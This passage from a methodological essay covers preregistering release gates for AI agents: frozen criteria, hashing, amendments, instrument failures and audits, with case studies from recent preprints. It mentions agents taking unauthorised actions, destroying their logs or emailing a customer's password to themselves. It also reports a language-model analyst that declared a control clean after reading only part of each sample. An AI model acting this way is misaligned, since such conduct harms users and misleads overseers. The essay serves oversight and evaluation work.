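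Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) write in *The Preregistration Revolution* that hindsight and wishful thinking lead honest researchers to mistake an explanation they found after seeing the data for a prediction. Registering predictions beforehand protects both researchers and their readers from this mistake.

A team could adjust many parts of a gate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper by Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, shows how much such choices can matter. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, as people's do. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between that number and the true answer, three ways of mentioning that number, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The measured effect ranged from below zero to more than 1, while the typical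 human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have used a defensible design and reported a human-like bias, no bias or a reversed one.

A Bayesian gate also needs its criteria fixed before the data come in, mainly because the people who choose them usually want the agent to pass. The Bayesian argument about stopping is sound once the prior and the definition of an event are fixed, but someone has to choose them. After 200 clean runs, a prior that treats all event rates as equally probable gives an 87% probability that the rate is below 1%. A team could instead say that it had expected a rate of about 1% all along and use a prior worth 98 further clean runs. The probability then rises to just over 95%, and the agent passes a gate set at 95%. Both priors are defensible, so a team that chose after seeing the data could pick the one that lets the agent pass.

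The objection of Szollosi and colleagues mostly doesn't apply to a gate, because a gate tests a rate and not a theory. They are right that fixing a bad definition early doesn't make it better. Hitchcock and Sober's condition explains why the date is still useful. Outsiders can't see every alternative that the team considered, and a date is much easier to check. A judge who could see all the alternatives would not need the date. If a regulator had imposed the rule on both teams, it would hardly matter that the second team did its paperwork late.

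### What a gate document contains

The *gate document* contains the written criterion, its consequences, and the names of the people responsible. A gate document for 473 runs with one event allowed could read as follows:

| Item | What the team writes | Risk if the team leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | The number of runs in which reviewers find at least one unauthorised action, under definition 4 | The team counts only serious actions |
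| Limit | At most one such run in 473 | The team picks a confidence level that suits the result |
| Denominator | Every run started on the frozen task list | Extra easy runs dilute the rate |
| Exclusions | Only runs that stop before the agent receives its task. The next task on a reserve list replaces each one | Awkward runs become "invalid" |
| Missing data | Reviewers read partial logs. An unreadable log counts as an event | Runs in which the agent destroyed its log disappear |
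| Ties | A third reviewer settles a split without knowing the count so far. A result that misses the limit by any amount is not a pass | Someone who knows what is at stake decides |
| First-stage data | They play no part in the verdict | The team counts them only if they help |
| Consequences | 0 or 1 event: release. 2 to 9: withhold and redesign the test. 10 or more: withhold and repair. Missed positive control: no verdict, new gate | A bad result starts a negotiation |
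| Who decides | A named person outside the development team, who may withhold the agent after a pass but may not release it after any other result | The person with most to gain decides |
| Who sees what | Reviewers do not know which runs come from the faulty copy. Developers see neither tasks nor results until the count is final | Developers train on the tasks, or reviewers become lenient near the limit |

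The rules for crashed runs need the most thought. In the first stage, 12 of 200 runs crashed. At that rate, about 28 of 473 runs would crash, so counting every crash as an event would fail even a perfect agent, while dropping every crash could hide harm. The team can avoid both problems by using one rule for crashes that happen before the agent receives its task and another for later crashes.

Exact limits also lead to disputes over near misses. Suppose the reserve list runs out and the team ends with one event in 472 runs, when 473 runs were required. Somebody will want to call that a pass, so the team should state beforehand that falling even one run short is not a pass.

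Vaccaro lists further details that matter for AI systems. The team should record the exact model version, since a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and should copy prompts word for word. It should also fix the limits on time, text length and retries. If a language model does the grading, the team must also freeze the grader's version and prompt, and decide what happens when the grader refuses to answer.

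Before the freeze, the team can test the document by giving it to two outsiders with a made-up case, for example one clear event, three unreadable logs and one run on which the reviewers disagree. Under the rules in the table, the count is four or five, and the result is inconclusive either way. If the outsiders reach different verdicts, the document has a gap that the team can still fix.

### The freeze and its proof

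The team can't write most of the criteria document before the first stage, because it doesn't yet know how runs crash or where reviewers disagree. It therefore normally freezes the document after analysing the first stage and before collecting any gate data, including data from a few trial runs on gate tasks. Rehearsals should use first-stage tasks.

Before the first stage begins, the team must settle the margin, the rule for whether to hold the gate at all, and any plan to count first-stage runs. Vaccaro's template allows a staged registration, in which researchers write down before the pilot how its results will change the design. In her example, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens (units of text) if accuracy falls below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it exceeds 90%.

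To prove when it fixed the criteria, the team can deposit the document in a public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, which stores a copy with a timestamp. A team that needs secrecy can use a *file hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the document from the string. The team gives the string to an outsider when it freezes the document. Once the team shows the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If the document is short and predictable, the team should add some random text before computing the hash, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents by hashing likely versions. The team's own version-control history is poor proof because the author of an entry can set its date.

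A timestamp shows only that a document existed on a certain day. It leaves several things open:

- *Whether the gate data already existed.* Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun. She admits that this guarantees nothing, although it raises the cost to their reputation if they lie.
- *Whether there were other documents.* A team could hash ten criteria and reveal the one that its agent passed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* notes that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A private hash has no such safeguard, so the outsider who receives it should log every deposit.
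- *Whether the team had searched for a criterion that works.* It could try many versions of the test and register only the last. This is why Vaccaro wants the history of the pilots in the registration.
- *Whether the criterion is any good.*

A team can give better evidence that its data are fresh by making them impossible to collect early. For instance, it could use the numbers from a public lottery held after the freeze to draw the gate's tasks from a large pool. Nobody could have known before the lottery which tasks would count, although the team might still have run the agent on the whole pool.

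Public registration can also be unwise. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, warns that researchers should not be obliged to publish dangerous results, and that registering a study and then not publishing it may itself reveal too much. If a gate tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, depositing the criteria privately with a trusted outsider seems better than registering them publicly.

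### Registered reports and amendments

A *registered report* adds a review of the plan. A journal's referees judge the question and methods before the data exist, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the paper whatever the result. After the study, the referees check that the researchers followed the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but selective reporting probably explains much of it.

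The forum post concludes that a journal of this kind for AI safety is probably not worthwhile, partly because it would need wide support and take up reviewers' time. A single gate needs much less, since one qualified outsider can review the document before the freeze and catch a bad criterion that a timestamp would not reveal. The team can give that reviewer the right to send the document back and promise to share the full result.

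Even a reviewed plan may need changes. For research papers, Vaccaro accepts departures that researchers disclose and justify. Readers can then take the change into account and discount the result. A gate needs a stricter rule because the agent may already be in use by the time anyone discounts the verdict.

A valid amendment has a date, a reason and a named author who has not seen the results that the change could affect. Clinical trials have long followed a similar practice. The international guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) lets statisticians update the analysis plan after a blind review, in which they examine the data without knowing who received which treatment, as long as they finish before anyone breaks the blind. A gate for a single agent has no treatment codes to hide, so anyone who sees the events sees the result. The person who writes amendments should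 therefore see only crash rates and similar technical information.

Suppose the team discovers after 60 runs that the agent had the wrong permissions. It can correct the permissions and start again on new tasks, but it must discard all 60 runs, including any that the error didn't affect.

Suppose instead that reviewers see the agent email a customer's password to itself, which the definition doesn't cover. The team should report the verdict under the frozen definition, and whoever decides on the release can withhold the agent even if it passes. A revised definition applies from the next gate. A late change that can only make the gate harder to pass does not add false passes, but it can block a good agent, so someone who opposes the release should not be able to make such a change alone.

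If a provider retires the model version under test, the team needs a new gate, though in a study that compares models, recording the substitution can be enough.

### Fukui's two-stage study in 16 languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui documented two updates to one registration when he had to substitute models. Another of his studies, which examined whether safety instructions work equally well in 16 languages, shows more clearly what a freeze between two stages can achieve.

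In each run, ten agents based on the model Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a closed facility. Over 15 turns, scripted events put them under growing pressure to take part in coercive acts. Fukui varied how many of the ten received a safety instruction in English, and computed two indices by counting keywords and other markers. The *pathology index* rises with sexual content and private monologue and falls with protective speech. The *dissociation index*, meant to capture agents that say the right things while withdrawing from the situation, rises with private monologue and protective speech and falls with sexual content.

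The first stage had 480 planned runs, in which either none or all of the agents received the instruction. After analysing them, Fukui registered four hypotheses on OSF at 12:30 pm on 21 February 2026. The second stage began at 12:47 pm, with 720 planned runs in which three, five or seven agents received the instruction. After he removed 26 duplicates from the pilot, 1,174 runs remained.

| Registered hypothesis | Result | Fukui's verdict |
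|---|---|---|
| Dissociation rises with the share of instructed agents | It rose overall (*p* < .0001) and in 15 of 16 languages | Supported |
| Pathology responds differently in two groups of eight languages | The groups differed (*p* = .0003). Pathology fell in one, which includes English, but not in the other, which includes Japanese and French | Supported |
| The effect changes abruptly when half the agents are instructed | A straight line fitted about as well | Not supported |
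| Dissociation rises more where the national culture accepts unequal power, with a correlation above 0.3 | The correlation was 0.47 (*p* = .064) | "Supported by criterion" |

Fukui followed the right order and also fixed the scale of both indices from first-stage averages, so that the new runs could not shift it. The weakness is that the first test covers all 1,174 runs, including the first-stage runs he had already analysed when he registered the hypothesis. Those runs lie at the two extremes, 0% and 100%, where they have the most influence on a slope. In the planned design they supply about 86% of the information about the slope, so the test mostly repeats what he already knew.

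He had also sorted the languages into two groups by the direction of their change in the first stage. This sorting guarantees that the groups differ in first-stage data, so only second-stage runs can test the second hypothesis. In a rough check using the published averages, the pathology index rose by 0.11 in one group and fell by 0.10 in the other as the share of instructed agents went from 30% to 70%. The difference is in the registered direction, but the languages vary so much that it is only about one standard error.

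The correlation limit of 0.3 was easy to meet. Fukui chose it after seeing a correlation of 0.56 in the first stage, and with only 16 languages, the correlation between two unrelated quantities would exceed 0.3 about 13% of the time. The hypothesis about an abrupt change failed. It was the only one of the four whose answer could not have been suggested by the first stage, which had no intermediate shares.

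Readers also have to check which parts of a paper a registration covers. Fukui describes all four of his studies as preregistered in his abstract, but says in his methods section the first was not.

### Registering before the model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* gives stronger proof that its confirmatory data were new, because the model that produced them came out six days after the registration. Thomas and colleagues asked whether a researcher who tunes a prompt until one model gives a false result would get the same false result from the next model.

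Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the researchers presumed that none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of consecutive food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no reason for the second day to be lower more than half the time. The researchers prepared 11 configurations of prompts and settings, some deliberately slanted. They counted a configuration as successful p-hacking if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

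After testing 14 existing models, the researchers registered the data, the configurations, both thresholds and the treatment of invalid answers. They also defined which future models would be eligible, in enough detail for an outsider to apply the rule. An eligible model had to be a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, available through a particular service, and not a "mini" or specialised version. If more than half of a model's answers were invalid, they would discard its results.

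Seven configurations had produced a false result on GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration. Six of them no longer did so on Grok 4.20, the confirmatory model. Five later models served as follow-up. Across all 20 models, the false result failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). When the researchers imitated a cheat who registers the most promising configuration, the false result still failed to carry over at least 60% of the time. Real effects that they built into the diary data survived a change of model about as well as they survived a repeat on the same model.

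Six out of seven comes from a small sample, and its 95% interval is about 49% to 97%. GPT 5.4 was also missing from the registered list of pilot models, although this hardly matters. All five false results would have disappeared with GPT 5.3 Chat, which was released two days earlier.

The diary threshold is a bigger problem because tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would give 53 or more "second days" 31% of the time. The paper says that significance would require 59. About a quarter of usable combinations of model and configuration reached the threshold. If tuning had no lasting effect, roughly three quarters of the false results would therefore disappear on the next model, which is close to what happened. Committing in advance protects against lucky results of this kind, but the diary task shows little about deliberate slants.

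The reviews are more informative. Among them, 26% of false results carried over, compared with the roughly 12% of all combinations that reached the threshold, so some slants persist. Presenting ten reviews at once produced false results on three successive models.

Waiting for a newer model would not be enough without committing to a plan. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that gave a false result, and a researcher free to search configurations would have found it. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days between releases in the period studied.

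This protocol suits general claims, such as that a safeguard works on a certain kind of language model. A release gate concerns one particular agent, so the team cannot substitute the next agent and has to get its fresh data from new tasks.

### Criteria that are wrong or too well known

In a two-stage design, the team freezes its criterion only after the first stage has exposed vague definitions and unreliable tools. This reduces the problem often raised by people who dislike fixed criteria, that a team knows too little at the start to choose well. It also reduces a risk that Vaccaro concedes, that a strict plan sometimes forces researchers to report an analysis they later recognise as poor.

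If doubt remains, the team can freeze more than one version. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of models, prompts and settings with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst result. A team that can't tell which of three prompts its customers will use could require the agent to pass with all three. This takes more runs, but the team doesn't have to guess the right prompt in advance and can't pick one after seeing the results.

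If the criterion still turns out to be wrong, the team has a record of the mistake and can correct it before the next gate. Thomas and colleagues kept their threshold of 53% and showed how the results change at other values, so readers can judge the weakness. Moving the threshold to 59% after seeing the data would have made it easier to defend, but readers would have had to wonder why it changed.

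Developers may aim at a criterion once they know it. For example, they could train an agent to avoid the deletions counted in the gate without making it more careful elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the team can tell developers what they need to know, which is the limit, what counts towards it and the consequences, but keep the tasks secret until the gate is over.

Developers need the logs of failed runs to repair their agent, but those logs also show them what the tasks look like. The team should hand over the logs, retire the tasks and write new ones for the next attempt. If an agent does much better on retired tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty, its developers have probably trained it to pass the test. If it does equally well on both, the training has made it safer on tasks of that kind, which is what the gate was meant to encourage.

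## Reading the verdict and finding its faults

Suppose the agent takes one unauthorised action in 473 gate runs, which counts as a pass under the frozen rule. This result supports a much narrower claim than that the agent is safe.

### What each result allows the team to say

| Result in 473 runs | What the team may say | What it may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (0 or 1 event) | "On tasks like last month's, version 2.3 takes an unauthorised action, under definition 4, in fewer than 1% of runs. An agent at 1% would pass this test one time in twenty." | "The agent is safe", or "there is a 95% chance that its rate is below 1%" |
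| Inconclusive (2 to 9 events, for example 4) | "The rate lies between 0.3% and 1.9%, with 95% confidence on each side." | "The agent nearly passed", or "we found no evidence of a problem" |
| Fail (10 or more events) | "On these tasks, version 2.3 exceeds 1%." | "This agent can't be made safe." |

The share of passing agents that are bad depends on which agents reach the gate, so it can differ from a false-pass rate of 5%. Suppose some agents have a true rate of 1% and the rest have a true rate of 0.1%. If there are equally many of each, about 5% of passes go to agents at 1%. If nine in ten agents are at 1%, they get about a third of the passes.

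A pass applies only to the version tested, and a team that runs its agent on another company's model may find it hard to tell which version that is. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, a preprint, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a hosted model 100 requests to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, then repeated the same requests a day later. The model gave the same ranking in 78 cases, but the model name and other details the provider returned were identical in all 100. On four providers' services, typical agreement between same-day repeats ranged from 74% to 88%. Zhu and Zhang conclude that results identified by model name alone describe only how the service behaved during the observation period.

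Random variation of this kind does not make a gate unreliable, because a rate averages over it, but an unannounced change of model could. The team should therefore report the dates of its runs and repeat a small part of the test at regular intervals after release.

A pass also covers only the conditions of the test. If an agent's rate is 0.2% on last month's kinds of task and 10% on a new kind, its overall rate exceeds the 1% margin once the new kind makes up more than about 8% of requests. The pass then no longer applies, even though the agent hasn't changed. Finally, a pass covers only the harms that the definition counts.

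### When the instrument fails

A gate can fail a good agent because the measurement is faulty. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 2% of clean logs and nobody checks the flags, a perfect agent will average nine or ten recorded events in 473 runs. It will fail outright almost half the time and practically never pass.

Zhu, of the University of Sheffield, and Zhang, of the network-design company Ranplan, ran into instrument failure while studying whether a language model can tell from the first steps of a calculation if the final answer will be right. Before testing this, they required the model's judgments to be stable. When the model judged four partial solutions a second time, it had to put them in nearly the same order, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.90. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

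The first version of their instrument gave a correlation of −0.63 between the original and repeat rankings. The model answered A or B, and the two letters swapped meanings in the repeat. Its bias toward one letter affected its answers about as much as its assessment of the solution did, so the swap tended to reverse the ranking. Zhu and Zhang then asked every question both ways and averaged the answers, which raised the correlation to 0.40. The estimated probability that an answer was right now typically changed by less than 0.01 in the repeat. But in about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so their readings were nearly tied and tiny changes reordered them.

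More data would not have helped. The instrument failed all 500 attempts in a simulation with up to 748,000 requests. The next-day test required 99 identical rankings out of 100, which was also out of reach for any instrument of this kind. Zhu and Zhang had frozen both limits without first measuring what their instrument could do. A later pilot that cost about 3 yuan showed that the 99% limit was unreachable, but by then the project had attempted almost 53,000 requests. This is a good reason to run such a pilot as a first stage, before freezing the limits.

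The records of the requests gave no warning. In the two later tests, every request arrived and every reply had the right format. A team therefore needs checks aimed at the measurement itself:

- Include a harmless control as well as a faulty copy of the agent, for example a script that cannot leave its own folder. If reviewers find events in the script's runs, the instrument is producing them.
- Have someone regrade the flagged logs, mixed with clean ones, without seeing the first grades.
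- Look at where the events fall. If they all come from one task template or one afternoon, the set-up may be at fault.
- Vary a feature of the test that should not matter, and see whether the result changes.

In the preprint *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), Justin Bronder of the company Corabo shows how much such features can matter. Bronder had a language model play a text adventure and declare how its quest had ended. At first it could choose only "complete" or "unreachable", and it made one of these strong claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added "incomplete" as an option, strong claims fell to 7 of 40 on the same game files. Some of the change may have another cause, since the two sets of games took place at different times.

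In another comparison, Bronder added one sentence that explained how to win. False claims fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. Assuming the games are independent, a gate with a 10% margin for false claims would have failed the model without the sentence and passed it with the sentence. Part of the drop came from the player making fewer declarations, in 43 games without the sentence and only 10 with it. The measuring software also made errors. When one player wrote "But I do not halt yet", the software recorded that the player had halted and claimed success.

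If the agent caused the failure, the team withholds the agent, repairs it and prepares a new gate with new tasks. If the instrument caused the failure, there is no verdict. The agent stays withheld while the team repairs the instrument, checks it on first-stage material and freezes a new document.

People look harder for a broken instrument after a fail than after a pass. If they find one after every fail, they are repeating the gate until it passes. The gate document should define instrument failure in advance, and the team should run the same checks after every result. Someone outside the team should decide whether the definition applies.

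### Three failed gates and a misread result

Three early gates failed in *Located but Not Releasable*, the preprint by Xining Xun of Tsingjiao Information Science in Beijing. These gates worked like progression criteria. Xun studied a small language model that holds information about cause and effect but doesn't use it in its answers, and wanted to make the model use it.

The first gate required at least 25 of 50 test cases to show an effect large enough to measure, and only 11 did. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since the 95% interval around 11 in 50 runs from about 13% to 35%, below the required 50%. In those 11 cases, the best interventions restored about 80% of the missing behaviour. Without the gate, it would have been easy to report that figure and mention the other 39 cases only in a footnote. The second gate required the model to represent two kinds of evidence similarly,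 with a score of at least 0.7, but the highest score was 0.068. The third gate tested whether a detector still worked on unfamiliar kinds of cases. On the worst kind it scored 0.366, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

After these failures, Xun stopped trying to read the answer out of the model and looked for the place where an intervention would change its behaviour. That search passed its criteria. Xun then built a system in which a detector decides when to intervene, and tested it against five frozen criteria. The detector had raised no false alarms on its validation cases. In the final test, it fired on none of the 2,400 outputs that needed an intervention and on about 7% of the outputs where an intervention could only do harm.

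The system failed three of the five criteria. One of the two it passed required the intervention to leave a measure of the model's behaviour roughly unchanged, and an intervention that never ran could not change that measure. A team should check for this kind of empty pass whenever a criterion requires only that something does no damage.

Xun at first misread the fail, logging that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it. Only the records of individual outputs showed that the intervention had never run. To find out whether it would have worked, Xun registered a new test without the detector. The model's error fell from 0.382 to 0.264, still above the limit of 0.08, so the detector and the intervention were both inadequate. Xun then did not run the follow-up experiment, in keeping with a rule written beforehand. The evidence comes from one author and one very small model,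 but few reports trace a fail to its causes so carefully.

### Deviations from the frozen plan

Bronder discloses writing the rules for the first of three gates while the games were already running, but says nobody had read any results by then. If so, the results could not have influenced the rules, but an outsider cannot verify this. The timing of the second gate's rules is better documented. Bronder saved them 18 seconds before the main run began, and the run's log identifies the saved version. The games with the extra sentence about winning were a separate run, and its log shows that the code contained unsaved changes. Bronder thinks the changes were probably in a script for reading results, but the preprint's most striking comparison still depends partly on code that nobody can fully reconstruct.

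The first gate only decided how many times to repeat each game in later work, so writing rules during the run did little harm. For a release decision, such rules should not count as frozen, and the team should treat the results as first-stage data.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, were much stricter with themselves. Their preprint reports four studies of *harnesses*, meaning the prompts, limits and other software around a model. For the fourth study, they promised to log a fingerprint of every request before a certain stage began, but their software saved the fingerprints during the run. They disclosed this at the time but did not call it a deviation.

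After the results were known, a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, found that the study's rules did count it as a deviation. Under the same rules, any recorded deviation made every claim in the study descriptive only. Xu and Chen accepted this and repeated the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the twelve claims lost the label "criteria met".

They deserve credit for applying a rule that meant losing their results. But the rule would work poorly for a safety gate, because it treats a clerical slip the same as a moved limit, which gives people a reason not to record slips. It would also let a team cancel a fail by making a trivial deviation. A better rule would turn a pass into "no verdict" if the deviation could have helped the agent, and let a fail stand unless an outsider finds that the deviation could have caused it.

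### Common faults and the traces they leave

| Fault | Trace | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moved the limit after seeing the data | The reported limit differs from the frozen one, or lies just beyond the result | The deposited document and its hash |
| The team repeated the gate until it passed | The computing bill covers more runs than the report, or attempt numbers have gaps | A log of every attempt |
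| The team added exclusions late | Runs started do not equal runs counted plus runs excluded under the frozen rules | The logs of the excluded runs |
| The team swapped the measure | The headline figure does not appear in the frozen document | The original measure, computed on the same data |
| The team reports a first-stage finding as a verdict | Words such as "safe" or "meets the limit" refer to runs made before the freeze | The date of every run |
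| The amber band never stops anything | Every amber result led to a go-ahead, and nobody tested the remedies | A list of past amber results and what followed |
| A fail has no consequence | The release date did not move, or customers are using the failed version | Release records |

Late exclusions are often easy to detect by counting. Suppose a team starts 473 runs and excludes 28. An outsider reads all the logs and finds four unauthorised actions, three of them in excluded runs. If the exclusions were unrelated to harm, the chance of at least three of the four falling in those 28 runs would be less than one in a thousand.

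Zhu and Zhang make this check possible for their study. Their software counted each request before sending it, so the outcomes must add up to the total of 52,988: 52,574 replies, 413 failed transmissions and one request with no recorded outcome. They also list eleven occasions when they excluded data, with a reason for each.

Zhu and Zhang's next-day test shows how much changing the measure can change the result. The full ranking matched in 78% of cases, but the top choice matched in 95%, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions stayed in the same order. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these figures could have described the instrument as almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had committed in advance not to switch measures, and they reported a fail. They now advise choosing a measure that fits the later use, so a study that needs only the top choice should not require identical rankings.

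Sometimes readers learn of a change only because the team discloses it. Xu and Chen originally required a score to rise, but after their pilot they relaxed the requirement to allow a fall of up to five points, even though under the pilot's rules its results were not supposed to change the hypotheses. They made the change before registration and reported it. If they had not reported it, readers could have found it only by comparing the registered document with earlier drafts.

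An amber band can be judged only by the decisions that have followed amber results over time. Going ahead after one amber result may be sensible. HIP HELPER's investigators even recommended a full trial with two results in the stop band, and they gave reasons. But if ten amber results in a row lead to a go-ahead and no remedy is ever tested, the band has no effect.

### When the two stages disagree

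The gate decides the verdict, but the team should investigate a large disagreement with the first stage unless chance can explain it. If the first stage had no events in 200 runs and the gate has 6 in 473, a constant event rate would put all six in the gate about 12% of the time, which is unremarkable. With 10 events in the gate, the probability drops to 3%, and the team should look for a cause.

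It helps to compare the difference between the stages with the variation within each one. Zhu and Zhang at first called their failed next-day test "overnight drift". They then repeated the requests five times a day on two days and found typical agreement of 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so the night had made no difference. Without this comparison, a team may spend weeks looking for a change that didn't happen.

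If the difference between the first study's result and the gate's is real, the agent, the scanner or the mix of tasks has probably changed. In Xun's study, the detector looked good in calibration because the calibration cases did not resemble those in the final test. The gate's result is the better guide if its tasks are more realistic than the first study's. But if someone made the gate's tasks easier by mistake, the instrument has failed and a pass should be changed to "no verdict".

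Two stages can agree and both be wrong if they share a fault. Xu and Chen began with a search that seemed to find a better harness, and the improvement appeared again on new data. An audit then showed that the software had been sending the model the reference answers along with the questions. The second test used the same software, so it could not have exposed the fault. The audit did so partly by comparing the length of each request with what the request should have contained.

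Xu and Chen then planted six known faults in their pipeline, one at a time, with several models. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, the fault changed the reported score by more than five points and a repeat on new data showed about the same change. The design practically guaranteed this in seven of the nine, so the count is not an estimate of how often this happens in general. The results do show that new data protect against chance and selective reporting but not against a fault that both stages share. At least one check should therefore use different software or different people.

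### A harm that no criterion covers

When reviewers see a harm outside the frozen definition, such as the emailed password in the earlier example, whoever decides on the release needs to know how common the behaviour is. The team should define that behaviour in writing and have reviewers search every log from both stages for it, including logs they have already cleared.

If customers make 100,000 runs a month, one case in 473 runs would mean about 210 cases a month, with a 95% interval from about five to nearly 1,200. That range is too wide for a verdict, but the team may still be able to decide what to do, because even five leaked passwords a month could be unacceptable. If the behaviour could hurt someone outside the sealed environment, the team should stop the test at once rather than complete all 473 runs.

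Reviewers found the password leaks by looking at these data, so the number of leaks only describes the data, even when it is alarming. To test for leaks, the next gate needs new tasks in which the agent could leak a password.

Teams are more likely to notice such things if they record more than the criteria require. In *Located but Not Releasable*, the figure that explained the fail, 0 of 2,400, came from an extra count that Xun kept for diagnosis, outside the five criteria.

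### When a person may overrule the gate

There is a strong case for letting someone withhold an agent that has passed, because a new harm may have appeared, the two stages may give conflicting results, or the tasks may no longer resemble what customers do. That person should give written reasons and state what evidence would change the decision.

Releasing an agent that has not passed is harder to justify, and the gate document for 473 runs forbids it. The best argument for allowing it is that withholding an agent can also do harm. Suppose version 2.3 has an inconclusive result with three events, but it fixes a security hole in version 2.2, which customers will keep using if 2.3 is withheld. Releasing 2.3 may then be the safer choice. The team could have foreseen this case and written a criterion that compares the two versions, but it won't foresee every case.

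If an organisation does allow such releases, it needs conditions that keep them from becoming routine:

- The decision rests on a fact that the team did not have at the freeze. A second opinion about the margin is not a new fact.
- The person who decides is outside the development team and does not gain from the release.
- The published verdict remains "inconclusive" or "fail", with the reasons for the override next to it.
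- The release is limited, for example to a few customers and with human approval for every deletion.
- It ends on a fixed date unless the agent passes a new gate first.
- The organisation publishes how often it has used this power.

If someone releases one in ten of the agents that don't pass, an agent at the margin reaches customers 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of the time, almost three times the gate's nominal false-pass rate of 5%. If they release one in five, the figure rises to 24%.

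### Questions for an outside reviewer

A reviewer should ask for logs and not only summaries. Before Bronder's third gate, an independent audit found that the lead analyst, itself a language model, had declared a control condition clean after reading only about the first third of the text in each sample. The problem appeared later in the games. These questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. When did the team freeze the criterion, and who outside the team can confirm the date?
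2. Does the reported measure, with its limit and denominator, match the frozen document?
3. How many times did the team attempt this gate, and what happened each time?
4. Do the runs started equal the runs counted plus the listed exclusions, and what is in the excluded logs?
5. Did reviewers find the planted faults, and did the harmless control stay clean?
6. Would the team have questioned the instrument if the result had been the opposite?
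7. Which version, tasks and harms does the verdict cover, and what has changed since?
8. Did anyone see a harm that the criteria do not cover?
9. What happened after the last result that was not a pass?

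## A worked case: heart risk of diabetes drugs

In December 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started asking drug companies to show that new drugs for type 2 diabetes do not cause too many heart attacks and strokes. A drug had to meet one limit before approval and usually a stricter one afterwards. This staged gate lasted until 2020. Its first stage was itself a pass-fail test, unlike the first stage in the agent example, because a drug that met the looser limit could go on sale before anyone knew whether it met the stricter one.

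### How FDA came to set the limits

The FDA approves diabetes drugs for lowering blood sugar, which doctors measure with a blood test called HbA1c. According to Chong's slides for an FDA advisory committee (*Introductory Remarks*, 2018), lowering HbA1c reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but the test is not a useful proxy for heart disease.

A drug could therefore meet the blood sugar standard and still harm the heart. In a background document for the same committee, FDA (2018) lists cases that raised this concern. In a trial from 1970, patients on tolbutamide died of cardiovascular disease about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. Of 2,374 patients on muraglitazar, 35 died or had a heart attack or stroke, as did 9 of 1,351 patients in the comparison groups. FDA never approved that drug. In 2007, researchers combined 42 trials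 of rosiglitazone, which was already on the market, and estimated that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%.

The rosiglitazone analysis did the most to bring about the rule, though it was weak evidence. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, notes that its 95% interval ran from a 3% to a 98% increase and that many researchers criticised its methods. FDA lifted its restrictions on prescribing rosiglitazone in 2013, after a review of another trial, and ended the drug's special safety programme in 2015. Turner is not neutral, since he told an FDA committee in 2007 that the analysis deserved no weight, but FDA's later decisions support him. The case for a rule did not depend on rosiglitazone, however, because HbA1c could not reveal a heart risk in any drug.

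When FDA consulted its advisers in July 2008, most thought a company should rule out a risk ratio somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4. The risk ratio is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group.

### How the rule worked

FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set the two limits on the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for that ratio. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits justified approval, the company generally had to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, a further trial might be unnecessary. The document was formally a recommendation, but FDA could legally require the later trial.

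FDA did not explain in the guidance why it chose these numbers. The practical reason for a looser first limit is the number of events each one takes. In a trial with two equal groups and *d* events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√*d*. To have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of *M* when the drug has no effect, a company needs

*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *M*)² ≈ 42 / (ln *M*)².

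This gives 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3, as in Chong's slides. If 3% of patients have an event each year, the first limit requires about 4,070 patient-years and the second about 20,370. Earlier drug programmes had recorded far fewer events. FDA counted 40 for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin in the trials that supported their original applications. A single limit of 1.3 before approval would have delayed new drugs for years, at a time when FDA thought patients needed more of them.

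The looser limit lets some harmful drugs reach patients for a while. The following chances of passing assume the event numbers above and one analysis per limit.

| True risk ratio | Passes the 1.8 limit (122 events) | Passes the 1.3 limit (611 events) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
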